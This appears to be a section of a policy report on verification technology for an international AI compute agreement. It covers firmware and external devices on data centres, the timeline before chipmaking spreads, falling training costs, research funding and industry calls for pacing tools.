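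Firmware updates are the quickest option for chips already in use, and CNAS suggested using them in the short term to link exported chips to the terms of their export licences. They would not reach every chip or stop a state with its own laboratories, so an agreement would also need external devices. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of a system for rival states, relies on equipment that operators can add to existing data centres, but it does not address undeclared sites. Cankaya expects operators to introduce taps on a data centre's internal network in phases and to sample the traffic instead of recording it all. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether external devices can cover every kind of chip.

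Governments could also scrap old chips, or ban the production of insecure ones and let the old ones become obsolete. Scrapping would give the strongest assurance but destroy equipment worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A production ban would be much cheaper but leave old chips running for years. The most practical plan is probably to fit external devices at the biggest sites first, while inspectors look for the rest.

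Some preparation requires no research. Scher and Thiergart want governments to track resales of AI chips, make large cloud companies report where their data centres are, and offer small owners incentives to house their chips in larger facilities. They also advise against putting AI data centres on sensitive military sites, where inspectors would be least welcome. Each of these steps would shorten the search for chips after an agreement.

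### How long the window stays open

A few firms make nearly all advanced chips, so a few governments could require security features in almost every new one. Ansari expects this advantage to weaken by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. China is investing heavily in its own chipmaking, and assessments of how far behind it is differ widely. Developers have also trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections, although these models were far smaller than the leading ones.

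If research starts at the end of 2026, secure chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, just too late for Ansari's pessimistic date but well before the optimistic one. If research instead starts when an agreement is signed, even the fastest case misses the pessimistic date by about two years, and the slowest finishes at the end of 2036. Plan A assumes a similar window of ten years before someone could build up computing power that nobody can track.

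These dates are rough, and the window would not close all at once. The window also matters less between the two signatories than Ansari's argument suggests, because if China joined an agreement, its government could order Chinese chipmakers to include the features, just as Washington could order Nvidia to. The spread of chipmaking would do more harm through countries outside the agreement and secret factories inside member countries. Very strict export controls could make matters worse. Ansari cites a model in which they speed up the rival's own chip industry.

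More efficient training weakens control even if chipmaking stays concentrated. Besides the threefold yearly fall in the compute that a given capability needs, Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Together, these trends cut the cost of reaching that capability by a factor of 3 × 1.3 = 3.9 each year. Over four years the reduction is

3.9^4 ≈ 231.

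A training run that cost $100 million when governments signed would cost about $430,000 by the time the secure chips were widespread. Far more groups could afford it, and they would need far fewer chips. A ban on research into better training methods might slow these changes, but governments would have to enforce it with the verification methods available at the start.

### Who pays for the research

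Very little money has gone into this work. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million of funding in 2024 and a further $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025. At 2025 prices, $4.1 million would buy about 130 H100s. By comparison, seismology under Project Vela and related programmes cost roughly $20 million a year, before adjusting for inflation.

Much of the 2024 money probably went to FlexHEG. The 2026 forecast reports that projects on the design received about $4 million in November 2024 from two private funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. ARIA, a British government research agency, also gave support. Developers demonstrated an early prototype that November, but by early 2026 no FlexHEG project was active. The forecast attributes this to the cost of hardware security and the lack of customers willing to pay for it.

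Amodo Design and Lucid Computing are still building their pilots, and public money supports the team that will try to break Lucid's system. But the field is still small. *Fides* reports that Amodo identified 17 engineering tasks that its approach requires and found only four active, with most of the others not started or not on track. No one appears to have published a total for spending in 2026.

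IFP has proposed a much larger effort. It wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to lead a consortium with industry that would build test equipment and a fully verifiable data centre. It also recommends philanthropically funded prizes, and research programmes at the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. CAISI would receive at least $84 million a year, but that would cover all its work, not just verification. Neither Congress nor the agencies have publicly committed money on that scale to verification.

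CNAS suggested a way to pay for chip security without a public budget. The government could promise companies better access to restricted export markets if they built specified security features into their chips. This might work well for Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips abroad, but it would give Chinese chipmakers no reason to add the features.

### The industry's own staff ask for tools

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems increasingly do themselves. The signatories, more than 1,300 by IFP's later count, include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Choussat and Khoja report that OpenAI and Anthropic also officially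 endorsed the message.

The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to confirm that every company was doing so, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had spoken to many of them and said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*). The signatories' concern about missing tools is good evidence that people inside the industry don't think verification is ready. But the statement is brief and does not say which tools are missing, and few of the signatories are likely to be specialists in verification.

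The US government does not appear to have replied publicly to the request, though it has acted on individual models. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. The United States and China have not announced a joint programme to develop verification tools under their AI dialogue.

AI companies could do some of the work without waiting for the US government. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like AI companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily. The companies own the data centres that researchers need for realistic tests, and lending a few racks of chips would cost them little.

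### How weak will slows the engineering

Verification technology is immature partly for political reasons. Chipmakers have little reason to develop features that no customer wants and no law requires. Engineers also need to know which rules they are building for. Amodo Design has asked companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some of its tools can check only one kind of claim. The 2026 forecast adds about a year to its estimates if chipmakers wait for governments to draft a policy before starting serious work.

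If leading chip firms had begun a full effort when the CNAS report came out in January 2024, its estimate suggests they would have finished development between July 2025 and January 2028. Even in the slowest case, they would have finished before an agreement at the end of 2028.

Money alone might not have solved the hardest problems, such as detecting backdoors in finished chips. A larger budget also cannot make up all the lost time, because chip design, manufacturing and installation have to happen largely in sequence. A government that commits to verification in 2028 can pay for more engineers, but most of the chips it needs to verify will already be in use.
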